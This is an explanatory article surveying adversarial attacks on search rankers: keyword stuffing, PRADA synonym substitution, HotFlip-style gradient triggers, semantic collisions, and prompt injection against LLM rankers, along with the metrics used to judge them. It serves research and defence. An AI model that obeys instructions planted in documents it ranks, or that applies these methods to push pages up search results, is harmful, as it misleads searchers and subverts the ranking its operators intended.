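# Adversarial attacks on neural ranking models and on LLM rankers

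## How rankers score documents and what an attacker can change

A neural ranking model is a neural network that estimates how relevant a document is to a search query, so that a search engine can show the most relevant documents first. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate edit to a document that moves it up the results without making it more relevant. Researchers have published many of these attacks since about 2020, some of which change only a few words. Many search systems now use large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to order results. LLMs take their task from written instructions, so they may also follow instructions that an attacker puts in a document.

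A trained ranker is a model that learns to score relevance from labelled examples of queries and documents. It outputs a number and takes no instructions. An LLM ranker is a general instruction-following language model prompted to judge or order documents.

### From a query to a ranked list

Search engines rank pages in stages because running a slow model over millions of pages for every query would take too long. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes the usual arrangement, in which a fast first-stage retriever picks a small set of candidates from the whole collection and a slower reranker orders them.

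The traditional first-stage retriever is BM25, a formula with no neural network. It raises a document's score for each query word the document contains, with more credit for rare words, diminishing returns for repetition and a correction for length. In a query about passport renewal, "passport" and "renewal" count for a lot and "how" for almost nothing. A page that mentions only "processing times for replacing a travel document" gets almost no credit, although it may answer the question. A dense retriever can find that page. It is a trained model that turns the query and each document into separate vectors, then ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The engine can compute the document vectors in advance, which keeps the search fast, but the model never processes the query and the document together.

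Liu and colleagues write the score of any ranker in one general form:

f(q, d) = g(ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d))

Here ψ extracts features from the query q, φ from the document d, and η from the two together, and g combines these features into a score. A dense retriever usually has no η, but a reranker can use one because it scores only a few hundred candidates.

In older rerankers, engineers designed the features by hand. In this approach, called feature-based learning to rank, each query-document pair is described by a list of numbers, such as how often the query words occur, and a training procedure learns to combine them into a score. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, used 26 such features with two standard learners. RankSVM computes a weighted sum of the features, and LambdaMART adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

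A cross-encoder takes the query and one document as a single text, without the hand-made features, and outputs one score. Every word can influence how the network processes every other word. The engine scores each candidate this way and sorts by the results. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) attacked a publicly available cross-encoder that reorders BM25's top 1,000 passages. In their tests, this reordering raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.184 to 0.395. The metric is one divided by the position of the first relevant result, or zero if that result is below the top ten, averaged over queries.

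An LLM ranker can take the cross-encoder's place in the pipeline, and there are several ways to prompt it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, distinguish four:

- Pointwise: the prompt holds the query and one document, and the model's output yields a relevance score. This often requires access to the probabilities behind the model's words, which many proprietary models do not expose.
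- Pairwise: the prompt holds two documents, and the model names the more relevant one. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, so comparing them all is expensive.
- Setwise: the prompt holds a small set, and the model names the best document in it. A sorting procedure repeats this until it has an order.
- Listwise: the prompt holds a list, and the model writes out the whole list in a new order.

Their own full pipeline retrieves the top 1,000 documents with BM25, passes the first 100 to the LLM and sorts those with setwise prompts of four documents each. Under a pointwise prompt, an attacker's edit can change only the judgement of the edited document. The other schemes place the edited text in the same prompt as competing documents, so it can refer to them or to the task of choosing among them.

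### Built from a language model, or following instructions

Nearly every recent ranker is built on a language model, but not all of them follow instructions. The typical cross-encoder is a version of BERT, a network that Google first trained to fill in missing words. Search engineers then train it further on labelled query-document pairs, so that it maps text to a score. If a page contains the sentence "rank this document first", those words may raise or lower its score as any other words might, but the cross-encoder doesn't treat them as a command.

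Some systems are harder to classify. monoT5 uses T5, a model that generates text, and engineers trained it to answer a fixed template with the word "true" or "false". The ranking score comes from the probability of "true". monoT5 is a trained ranker, even though it looks like a language model answering a question, because the template never changes and training fixed what the answer means. The template can still affect the ranking, and Liu and colleagues report work in which planting words such as "true" in a document shifted its score. LLMs with a trained scoring layer, such as RankLLaMA, are also trained rankers. Engineers feed a large generative model's internal representation of the query and document into one extra layer that outputs a number, and train the whole model on labelled pairs. Such a model may have billions of parameters, but it generates no text while ranking.

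RankZephyr is a chat model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on orderings produced by larger GPT models. It belongs with the LLM rankers because it reads a listwise prompt with numbered passages and writes out an order. It is a less clear case, though, because its fine-tuning concentrated on one task, and only experiments can show whether that makes it less responsive to stray commands than a general chat model.

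### The attacker's problem

Return to the passport query, and suppose that a travel agency's page about its paid express service sits at rank 74 among the candidates. The agency cannot touch the ranker, the query or anyone else's page. It can edit its own. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, a study of attacks that swap words for synonyms, state the problem like this. Given a query q and a target document d, find an edited document d′ such that

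rank(q, d′) < rank(q, d), subject to sim(d, d′) ≥ ε

A smaller rank is a better position. The function sim measures how similar the two versions are in meaning, usually by comparing vectors that a separate model produces from them, and ε is the lowest similarity the experimenters accept. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the agency could replace its page with a copy of the top result. Studies usually also cap the amount of text changed. Wu and colleagues allow changes to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a full document and 20 in a short passage, while Chen and colleagues insert one sentence of at most twelve words. Liu and colleagues combine the two aims into a single quantity to maximize, K − rank(q, d′) + λ · sim(d, d′), where K is the number of top results that matter and λ is the weight given to similarity with the original.

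The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can learn about the ranker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the ranker's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each word's vector would move the score. In a black-box attack, the weights are hidden. Wu and colleagues distinguish score-based black-box attackers, who see each candidate's relevance score, from decision-based attackers, who see only the positions. They argue that the decision-based setting is the realistic one for web search. Attackers in that setting often train a surrogate, a model that imitates the hidden ranker. Even this setting assumes more feedback than a real website owner would get, because Wu and colleagues' method checks the document's new rank after each substitution, and the owner could do that only as often as the search engine re-indexes the page. Other attacks need no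 feedback, such as pasting the query at the top of the page or instruction injection, which places a command to the LLM ranker in the document.

Chen and colleagues note that an attack on a reranker works only if the edited document gets through first-stage retrieval, but their study, like most studies of rerankers, leaves that stage out. The omission matters because an edit that replaces "renewal" with a synonym might raise the cross-encoder's score but remove the BM25 match that made the page a candidate. An attacker targeting a dense retriever instead starts with a document that the retriever does not return and tries to get it into the candidate set.

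The formula above is for a single query, but a real page has to rank for many. People also type "passport renewal time" and "renew passport fast", and the attacker rarely knows the exact wording. The attacker can instead look for one edit that improves the page's average rank over a set of queries. Liu and colleagues describe such attacks on groups of queries about the same topic, and corpus poisoning goes further by adding new passages that a retriever returns for many queries. Targeting many queries is generally harder, because text that closely matches one query leaves less room for text that matches the others. A high success rate on one known query therefore doesn't carry over to a set of queries.

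### From keyword stuffing to competing authors

Website owners were manipulating search rankings by hand long before neural rankers existed. Early search engines looked for query words in a page's body, title, web address and hidden description tags, and in the text of links that pointed to it. Spammers filled those fields with popular search terms, which is called term spamming or keyword stuffing. Engines also used the number and standing of the pages linking to a site, so spammers built networks of pages whose only purpose was to link to one another, which is called link spam. Practitioners call such tricks black-hat search engine optimization. White-hat optimization stays within the engine's rules and does not make the page worse.

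Keyword stuffing still works on neural rankers, but it is easy to detect. Wu and colleagues replaced a run of words in each target document with query terms, then reranked the candidates with a BERT cross-encoder. The target rose in 93.1% of cases on full web documents and 99.5% on short passages. A standard term-spam detector flagged between 81.0% and 99.4% of the stuffed documents, depending on its threshold, and human judges took only 6% of them for unaltered text, compared with 88% of the originals. Yet the stuffed documents had an average automatic similarity score of 87.9% to their originals. Requiring a minimum similarity score is evidently a weak guarantee that an edit will go unnoticed, and this limitation applies to every later attack that relies on such a score for stealth.

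However, most authors who compete for rank are not spammers, and a separate line of research treats them as players in a game. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) studies publishers who edit one document to rank well for several queries. It also describes an earlier result for the single-query game, that when publishers do not know exactly what raises a document's rank, mimicking whichever document ranked highest before is an equilibrium strategy. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) also studies such games and considers only white-hat edits.

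Goren and colleagues asked how much a learned ranking function moves when competing authors edit their pages. They began with the linear case, where the score is f(d) = w · d + b, with d the vector of features, w the learned weights and b a constant. An edit that changes the features by a vector v changes the score by w · v. It follows that an author can always raise the score, since an arbitrarily small increase in any feature with a positive weight will do it. So the bare question of whether an edit can raise the score tells us nothing about the ranker. The size of the effect does, and it has a ceiling:

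|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖v‖

When the weights are smaller, a given edit can change the score less and is less likely to swap two documents in the ranking. Regularization penalizes large weights during training, so it should make rankings more stable. From this, the researchers conjectured that any ranking function is more robust when its variance is lower, meaning that it depends less on the particular sample it was trained on.

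Goren and colleagues used documents from a competition among 52 students in an information retrieval course. Five or six students competed on each of 31 queries over eight rounds. They wrote documents of up to 150 words and earned bonus points towards their course grade for ranking high. From the second round on, each student could see the previous ranking and everyone's text. The researchers reranked these documents with their own versions of RankSVM and LambdaMART and measured how much the order changed from one round to the next. Stronger regularization made both rankers more stable, and LambdaMART, which is more flexible, was less stable than RankSVM.

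This supports the conjecture, but the evidence comes from two feature-based rankers and a classroom competition. The authors also all edited at once, so a change in the order reflects several edits together. Most of the edits were hardly attacks in the black-hat sense, since annotators judged 1,113 of the 1,279 documents relevant to their query, though the share fell as the competition went on. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary competitive editing can destabilize a learned ranking, but not that a ranker will promote a worthless page. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) applied the same approach to neural rankers, comparing the ranked list before and after authors' manipulations.

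### The test collections

Most of the later experiments use MS MARCO, which Microsoft built from real queries and pages from its Bing search engine. It includes a collection of about 3.2 million web documents, which average 1,129 words, and a collection of about 8.8 million passages, which average 58. Changing twenty words therefore alters less than 2% of an average document but about a third of an average passage. Researchers typically train the ranker on the several hundred thousand training queries, take some of the development queries (5,193 for documents and 6,980 for passages), and pick target documents from the ranked lists for those queries.

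MS MARCO usually marks only one document or passage per query as relevant. Wu and colleagues point out that a randomly picked target is therefore unlikely to be relevant. It is unlikely to be labeled relevant, but it may still answer the query, since nobody checked every passage. An attack that promotes such a passage arguably improves the results.

The Deep Learning track of TREC, an evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has fewer queries but better labels. Its test sets have 43 queries for 2019 and 54 for 2020. For each query, assessors graded many documents on a scale from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. With these grades, researchers can tell whether an attack put a worse document above a better one. Yin and colleagues use them to build their test cases and to measure the damage.

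### What counts as success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed, and it depends heavily on how the experimenters define success. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues count any improvement in rank, while Yin and colleagues require the model to choose the edited document first. If an edit lifted the travel agency's page from rank 998 of 1,000 to rank 940, it would count as a full success under the looser definition, even though searchers would be very unlikely to see the page.

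These goals differ widely in how likely they are to be met by chance. As a crude baseline, the last column of the table gives the success rate under each set-up for an edit that simply moves the document to a random position. These rates are calculated, not results from the studies.

| Study | Documents in competition | Where the target starts | What counts as success | Success by random placement |
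|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 100 | ranks 11 to 100 | any rise | about 55% |
| Chen and colleagues, easier targets | 1,000 | ranks 51 to 100 | any rise | about 7% |
| Chen and colleagues, harder targets | 1,000 | the bottom five | any rise | 99.7% |
| Yin and colleagues, pairwise | 2 | not the model's choice | chosen first | 50% |
| Yin and colleagues, setwise | 4 | not the model's choice | chosen first | 25% |

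The targets that Chen and colleagues call hard are the easiest by this measure, because a document at the very bottom of the ranking can hardly move anywhere but up. However, they are hard to bring to the top. Using the PRADA method on these documents, Chen and colleagues recorded an ASR of 68.0%, but only 0.02% of the documents reached the top ten. Random placement would have put 1% of them there. Pasting the query at the front of the same documents succeeded every time and brought 47.8% into the top ten. The two methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in ASR, but by a factor of more than two thousand in the top-ten rate, the share of target documents that end up among the first ten results.

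Rank boost, the average number of places gained, can also mislead, because it depends on how far a document could climb. Pasting in the query raised the bottom five documents by 955 places and those that started between ranks 51 and 100 by 70 places. Both gains are more than nine tenths of the distance to the top. The normalized version, which divides the gain by the starting rank, avoids this problem, but fewer studies report it.

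For LLM rankers, ASR also depends on which trials are counted. Yin and colleagues count only valid outputs, because a model sometimes returns something that is not a ranking. In one listwise test on the 2019 queries, Llama-3.3-70B gave valid outputs in 2,919 of 4,096 trials, and the attack succeeded in 1,595 of those. The ASR is 54.6% over valid outputs and 38.9% over all trials. Both figures are correct, but comparing studies requires knowing which denominator each one uses.

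nDCG@10 measures the quality of the top ten results as a whole for the searcher, whereas the measures above track the attacked document. It divides the relevance grade of the document at each position i by log₂(i + 1), so that lower positions count for less, then adds up the ten values and divides the sum by the highest sum that any ordering could reach. The result lies between 0 and 1. If a query has a single relevant document, nDCG@10 is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.39 when it comes fifth and 0 when it drops out of the top ten. On the 2019 queries, Yin and colleagues measured 0.506 for BM25 alone and 0.746 after Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, had reordered its candidates without any attack.

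A high ASR need not bring a large fall in nDCG@10. An attack that lifts one irrelevant document above another counts as a success but does the searcher no harm, and Yin and colleagues found test collections where the two measures diverged. The fall also depends on how many documents carry the attack. In their pipeline test, they inserted the attack text into every candidate with a relevance grade of zero, so they measured the loss when all the irrelevant candidates carry it. A single travel agency that edited one page would damage the ranking far less, even if that page took first place.

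## Replacing words with synonyms

Replacing one word with another is the smallest useful edit to a document. In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) measured how far such edits can lower the rank of relevant documents near the top of the results, whereas most later attacks try to raise a document's rank. Website owners have no reason to lower the rank of their own pages and usually cannot edit a competitor's, so the experiment is better read as a test of how sensitive rankers are than as a realistic attack.

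Their attacker can submit any query and document to the ranker and see the score, but has no access to gradients. The task is to find a change n to the document d that solves

minimize F(q, d + n) subject to ‖n‖₀ ≤ c

Here F is the ranker's score, ‖n‖₀ counts the changed words, and c is the number of changes allowed (one, three or five). A second version adds a penalty for the distance in meaning between each old word and its replacement, and a third penalizes only changes to query words. The search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidate edits, mixes them to produce new ones and retains the best. With 500 candidates and 100 rounds, an attack on a single document can require about 50,000 scores from the ranker.

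Raval and Verma attacked DRMM, Duet and KNRM, three neural rankers that do not use BERT. Each test query came with 50 documents, five of them relevant. Without any penalty, changing one word lowered every attacked document by at least one place, but replacing a random word with its nearest neighbour did the same to between half and two thirds of the documents. A drop of five places is a better test. On MS MARCO passages, the one-word attack lowered 89% of documents by that much with KNRM, 87% with Duet and 11% with DRMM, compared with at most 1% for random replacement.

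With a penalty on the distance between each old and new word, those rates fell to 45%, 3% and 0.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from replacements that were not close in meaning. One published example puts "allowing" into a sentence about the number of amendments to the US Constitution, where substituting it for almost any word would ruin the grammar. The similarity between original and edited texts was still around 0.97 after one change, because a single word has little influence on a score for the whole text.

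### The word substitution ranking attack

Wu and colleagues used word replacement to raise documents in the ranking instead, and named the task the word substitution ranking attack. They chose synonyms because misspelled, deleted or added words tend to break the grammar, which a spelling or grammar checker can detect. They set limits on similarity, the number of words changed and the number of synonyms considered for each word.

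*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) lets the attacker replace at most a fraction δ of a document's words. Each replacement must come from the word's fixed set of synonyms, which includes the word itself. If δ is 0.05, the attacker can replace up to ten words on a 200-word page. If each word has four alternatives, ten fixed positions allow 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million, and the attacker can also choose the positions. Trying every version is impractical, so the attacker needs a way to guess which words affect the ranking.

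Fixed synonym sets also help defenders, who know in advance which edits an attacker can make. They can train a model against those edits, as in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023), or try to prove that the edits can't succeed. But this definition of an attack assumes that every permitted version means the same as the original, and real synonym lists don't guarantee this.

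### How PRADA works

PRADA, the attack that Wu and colleagues designed for this task, uses gradients to find the important words. The hidden ranker reveals only positions, so the attacker first trains a surrogate. The attacker sends the hidden ranker a collection of queries and saves the ranked list for each one. The top k documents in each list then count as relevant and the others as irrelevant, although nobody has judged them. This borrows from pseudo-relevance feedback, an older search technique that treats the top results as if a user had confirmed them. The surrogate learns by minimizing

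L_s = (1/|Q_C|) Σ_c max(0, β − f_s(q_c, T_c) + f_s(q_c, R_c))

where Q_C is the collection of queries and f_s is the surrogate's score. T_c stands for the top k of the N documents that the hidden ranker returned for query q_c, and R_c for the rest. The loss for a query is zero once the surrogate scores the top documents above the others by a margin of at least β, which is often set to 1.

In the experiments, k was 1 and N was 100, so the surrogate learned which document the hidden ranker put first but nothing about how the ranker ordered the other 99. The researchers later attacked only documents from those 99.

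The attacker next needs a measure of how far the target document is from the top. PRADA compares it with every other document d′ in the list L:

L_RA = Σ_{d′} max(0, β − f_s(q, d + p) + f_s(q, d′))

where p is the edit. This loss falls as the surrogate's score for the edited document rises relative to its competitors. The importance of a token h_i is

I(h_i) = ‖∂L_RA / ∂e(h_i)‖²

where e(h_i) is the vector that represents the token inside the surrogate. The gradient has one number for each dimension of this vector, and squaring these numbers and adding them up gives the importance. PRADA considers only as many of the most important tokens as its limit on changes allows.

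To choose replacements, PRADA moves the vectors of these tokens in three steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The resulting vectors usually match no actual word, so PRADA looks for synonyms in a separate set of word vectors, which a procedure called counter-fitting has adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. The candidates are neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, and PRADA picks the one whose vector in the surrogate is closest to the moved vector.

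Finally, the attacker puts the chosen synonym into the document and queries the hidden ranker for the document's new position. If the document has risen, the attacker keeps the synonym. Otherwise, the attacker restores the original word and goes on to the next word.

### A small example

The numbers in this example are invented. The query is "passport renewal time", and the travel agency's passage reads: "Our agency prepares travel papers for busy clients and offers a quick renewal service." The hidden ranker gives the passage a score of 0.52, which puts it sixth, behind documents with scores of 0.92, 0.85, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. The agency sees the positions but not the scores. For simplicity, the surrogate's word vectors have two dimensions instead of hundreds.

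| Word | Gradient | Importance | Synonym tried | Hidden score | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| papers | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | documents | 0.60 | 5 | kept |
| quick | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.25 | rapid | 0.63 | 5 | undone |
| clients | (0.1, −0.2) | 0.05 | customers | 0.69 | 4 | kept |

The importance of "papers" is 0.8² + (−0.6)² = 1.00, so the attack starts with that word. Replacing it with "documents" lifts the passage to fifth place. Replacing "quick" with "rapid" then raises the score from 0.60 to 0.63, but the next competitor is at 0.64, so the agency sees no change in position and restores "quick". The last swap raises the score from 0.60 to 0.69 and the passage to fourth place. An attacker who could see scores would have kept "rapid", which would have given 0.72 and third place if the effects simply add up.

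The importance values were also a poor guide here, since "clients" ranked last but replacing it produced the largest gain. This can happen because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a vector, and replacing a word makes a larger change.

### What PRADA achieved

Wu and colleagues sampled 200 MS MARCO queries for full documents and 200 for passages. For each query they attacked nine targets, one from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100, for a total of 1,800 targets per collection. The hidden ranker was a BERT cross-encoder. The table compares PRADA with two traditional spam techniques and a crude baseline, all limited to 50 words in a document and 20 in a passage. "Raised" is the share of targets that gained at least one place.

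| Method | Documents: raised | Words changed | Similarity | Passages: raised | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First words replaced at random | 65.9% | 13.0% | 90.9% | 9.3% | 24.5% | 78.1% |
| Text copied from higher-ranked documents | 70.9% | 12.9% | 91.2% | 59.9% | 24.3% | 86.8% |
| Repeated query words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 87.9% | 99.5% | 24.0% | 85.6% |
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 95.2% | 91.4% | 7.8% | 93.2% |

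PRADA matched or nearly matched keyword stuffing while changing about a third as many words. It did worse on passages, perhaps because a short text has few important words to choose from, as the researchers suggest.

Even overwriting the first 50 words with random ones raised 65.9% of the documents, so a rise of one place is weak evidence of a skilful attack. PRADA also has an advantage because it undoes every swap that doesn't help, so a document cannot finish below its starting position, and the attack succeeds if just one of up to 50 attempts gains a single place. The study's automatic measures do not include how far the documents rose. In its one worked example, a page about Japan's system of government climbed from rank 60 to rank 35 for the odd query "government does do". Keyword stuffing took the same page to rank 38, and neither rank would bring it many readers.

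The number of permitted changes also limits the gain. Wu and colleagues varied the limit from 10 to 60 tokens and found that a higher limit raised the success rate but made the text less similar to the original. Even with no limit, the attacker couldn't add new information, because synonyms only rephrase what the page already contains. If the travel agency's page doesn't mention how long a renewal takes, synonyms won't supply it. This probably partly explains why almost none of the very low-ranked passages that Chen and colleagues attacked with PRADA reached the top ten.

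Documents at both ends of the range were harder to raise. PRADA succeeded with 84.5% of targets that started between ranks 11 and 20, where the competition is strongest, and 87.5% of those between 91 and 100, which may have been too irrelevant to the query. *One Word is Enough* (2026) also reports that documents in the middle of the ranking were the most vulnerable to its attack, which uses gradients to edit a document with a single word related to the query. The attack succeeded about half the time while keeping documents over 97% similar to the originals.

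### Whether readers notice

The researchers also showed three annotators 1,080 documents in shuffled order: 360 originals, the same 360 altered by PRADA, and the same 360 after keyword stuffing. The annotators judged 85% of the PRADA versions to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals. They rated the grammar of the PRADA versions 3.23 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the originals and 1.69 for the stuffed versions. The modest rating for the originals suggests that many of these web pages were already badly written, which would make clumsy edits easier to miss than they might be on a carefully written page.

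Annotators were less satisfied when they saw each edited document next to its original. PRADA averaged 1.37 on a scale where 2 means the meaning is fully preserved and 1 means it is partly preserved, so at least 31% of the ratings must have been below 2. The automatic similarity score of 95.2% barely reflects this.

In the published excerpt of the page about Japan, some edits are reasonable, such as changing "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful". Others replace a word with a different form of it, or with a different pronoun, instead of a synonym. For example, "constitutional monarchy" became "constitution monarchy", "it awards the vote" became "he awards the vote", and "did japan have" became "did japan has".

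Such errors come partly from the word vectors that supply the candidates. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts the replacements from common substitution methods into words with the right sense, words with the wrong sense, other forms of the same word, and antonyms. For "on", the thirty candidates from counter-fitted vectors included "dated", "days", the French "sur" and the Spanish "sobre". Later attacks have the same problem if they use the same vectors. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023), for example, uses a small neural network to choose which word to replace next, but takes its synonyms from counter-fitted vectors.

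The term-spam detector that had caught most of the keyword stuffing flagged only 7.1% to 19.2% of the PRADA documents, depending on its threshold. Liu and colleagues point out that this detector can only catch edits that add query terms. Synonym attacks mostly don't add them, so the result is little evidence that PRADA would evade a grammar checker, which might well flag "did japan has".

### How much depends on the surrogate

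Wu and colleagues removed parts of PRADA to see which ones mattered. When they picked the words to replace at random instead of by importance, the success rate on documents fell from 96.7% to 86.1%. When they moved the word vectors in random directions instead of following the gradient, it fell only to 94.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they removed the last stage and replaced every important word with the word closest to its moved vector, it fell to 39.6%. This last variant drops both the synonym lists and the check against the hidden ranker, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Still, PRADA's success seems to depend more on the last stage than on the surrogate's gradients.

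Giving the attacker the hidden ranker's own gradients raised success only slightly, from 96.7% to 96.8% on documents and from 91.4% to 94.4% on passages. When the researchers kept BERT as the surrogate but attacked Conv-KNRM and Duet, two rankers with quite different designs, success on documents fell only to 96.1% and 95.7%. These results don't show that any surrogate will do, because the attacker tested every swap on the real ranker, so a bad suggestion from the surrogate wasted an attempt but did no lasting harm. If a page were re-indexed once a day, the same checks would take a website owner up to 50 days, and competing pages would change in the meantime. An owner who skipped the checks would have to rely on the surrogate alone.

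The surrogate in these experiments was also unusually good. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.347 on documents and 0.331 on passages, compared with 0.381 and 0.344 for the hidden ranker. The two models are therefore about equally good at placing the labelled answer near the top, but they may order the other documents differently. Chen and colleagues measure agreement more directly, by comparing the surrogate's top ten documents and full ranking with the hidden ranker's.

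Training such a surrogate takes many queries. Wu and colleagues used the MS MARCO test queries, 5,793 for documents and 6,837 for passages. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers on search systems often have enough training data, because every query returns a whole ranked list. With PRADA's settings, one list of 100 documents provides 99 comparisons between a supposedly relevant document and an irrelevant one, so the document queries alone provide more than half a million comparisons. But Chen and colleagues object that collecting thousands of lists on the right subjects may be infeasible outside the laboratory. A commercial search engine may also use signals such as links, which a surrogate trained only on text cannot learn. Wu and colleagues left attacking a real search engine to future work.

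The choice of training queries also affects how well an attack works. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) tested an attack that combines edits of different sizes, from words upwards. When its surrogate model was trained on queries from Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO, mean reciprocal rank was 25.7% lower and the attack was weaker, though it still worked.

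One way around the problem is to use a generic ranker trained on public data instead of imitating the hidden one. *EMPRA* (2024) distinguishes this approach from training a surrogate on the hidden ranker's output. A generic ranker needs no retraining when the search engine changes its model, but an attacker can use it to find only weaknesses that the two rankers share. Another option is to use the surrogate only to choose among sentences that a separate language model has already written. Chen and colleagues found that this made their attack less dependent on the surrogate's quality.

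## Inserting tokens chosen by gradients

An attacker who inserts new tokens can choose from the ranker's whole vocabulary, not just synonyms. Gradients make it practical to search that many options. A trigger is a short run of tokens inserted to change the ranker's score.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose the travel agency puts the placeholder "the" at the front of its page and wants to replace it with the token that raises the page's score most. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so trying them all would take about 30,000 runs of the ranker for this one position. HotFlip, a method Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed for attacking text classifiers, estimates the effect of every swap from one run and one gradient computation.

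Let e_t be the vector of the current token t, e_w the vector of a candidate w, and S(e) the ranker's score when the vector at this position is e and everything else stays fixed. Close to e_t, the score changes almost in a straight line, so

S(e_w) ≈ S(e_t) + (e_w − e_t) · ∇S(e_t)

Here ∇S(e_t) is the gradient of the score at the current vector. The estimated gain from the swap is therefore

gain(t → w) ≈ (e_w − e_t) · ∇S(e_t)

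The gradient is the same for every candidate token, so the attacker computes it once, takes its dot product with each embedding in the vocabulary, and picks the token with the highest result, or the lowest to push a document down. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the formula for one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. A swap then adds −1 in the old token's place and +1 in the new one's, so the estimate is the new token's entry in the gradient minus the old token's. Both versions give the same estimate because a token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding matrix.

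As an invented example, suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the score is S(x, y) = 0.3 + 0.6x − 0.25x² + 0.2y. The placeholder "the" has the vector (0.2, 0.1), where the score is 0.43 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2).

| Candidate | Vector | Difference from "the" | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visa | (2.2, 0.1) | (2.0, 0.0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| passport | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.32 |
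| hotel | (0.4, −0.9) | (0.2, −1.0) | −0.10 | −0.11 |

For "passport", the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48. The estimate is higher for "visa", but that swap does not raise the true score, because the slope along x falls as x grows and the estimate uses 0.5 throughout. As with PRADA's importance values, the gradient is reliable only for small changes. Attackers therefore use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, often a few dozen, then run the ranker on each and keep the one with the best true score.

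Each swap also changes the gradient at the other positions, so an attacker who wants to swap several tokens has to recompute it along the way. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the b best versions of the text after each change. Making r changes this way takes on the order of b × r runs of the model. Running the model on every possible swap instead would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

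HotFlip first changed single characters, which usually leaves a word recognizable. Replacing whole words was harder because the new word could change the meaning of the sentence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Inserted tokens don't have to meet these requirements because they leave the original sentences intact. Researchers have since applied HotFlip's gradient approximation to dense retrievers and, in the greedy coordinate gradient method, to LLMs.

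### Unrelated text with a high relevance score

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, looked for text that has nothing to do with a query but that a model scores as relevant to it. They call such a text a semantic collision. For a query q, the attack seeks the text c that solves

maximize S(q, c), with c unrelated to q

To keep c unrelated to the query, the researchers banned the query's content words and between 500 and 2,000 other words that the model scored as most similar to it. They assumed white-box access.

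One attack optimizes all token positions together instead of swapping one token at a time. Each position t starts as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, with weights softmax(z_t/τ), where z_t holds one adjustable number per word and τ controls how strongly the mixture favours a few words. The model receives the weighted average of the word vectors, so the attack can adjust z_t by following the gradient. Because this average is not a real word, a beam search then picks real words from left to right by their true score. The two steps repeat until the score stops rising.

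This "aggressive" version produces gibberish. Two other versions instead maximize

(1 − β) · S(q, c) + β · log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text and β sets its weight. The "regularized" version adds this term to the same search and fills part of the text with very common words, because language models give high probability to repetition. The "natural" version builds a sentence word by word from a language model's suggestions, after gradient steps have shifted them towards words that raise the score.

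Song and colleagues attacked Birch, a ranker that takes 1,000 news articles from a BM25-based search, scores each sentence against the query with BERT, and adds the sentence scores to the BM25 score. For each of 50 queries, they inserted collisions into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000.

| Inserted text | Tokens | Reached top 10 | Reached top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, one swap at a time | 30 | 0.0% | 16.5% |
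| Aggressive | 30 | 49.9% | 86.7% |
| Regularized | 60 | 20.6% | 69.7% |
| Natural | 35 | 12.3% | 60.6% |

For the query "heroic acts", one article ranked first after gaining a string that began "colossal helmet vedic bro axes". A natural collision ending with "the japanese ship carrying the cargo of wheat from australia to sydney" reached rank 11. It is grammatical in places but makes no sense.

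Birch may be an unusually easy target because it scores each sentence separately, so the rest of the article can't dilute an inserted sentence's score. The collisions also depended heavily on the exact model. In a separate test on detecting paraphrases, 64.5% of aggressive collisions still worked on a BERT model trained from a different random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa, a similar network with different pretraining.

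### A few tokens at the front of a page

Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, used HotFlip itself, with far fewer tokens. To demote a document d for a query q, their attack looks for tokens x that solve

minimize Φ(q, d ⊙ x)

where Φ is the ranker's score and ⊙ means adding the tokens to the document or putting them in place of existing ones. To promote a document, it maximizes the same score. Added tokens start as blanks, and a beam search replaces them until the score stops improving. A "global" version minimizes or maximizes the average score over all queries, which yields a single set of tokens for any query.

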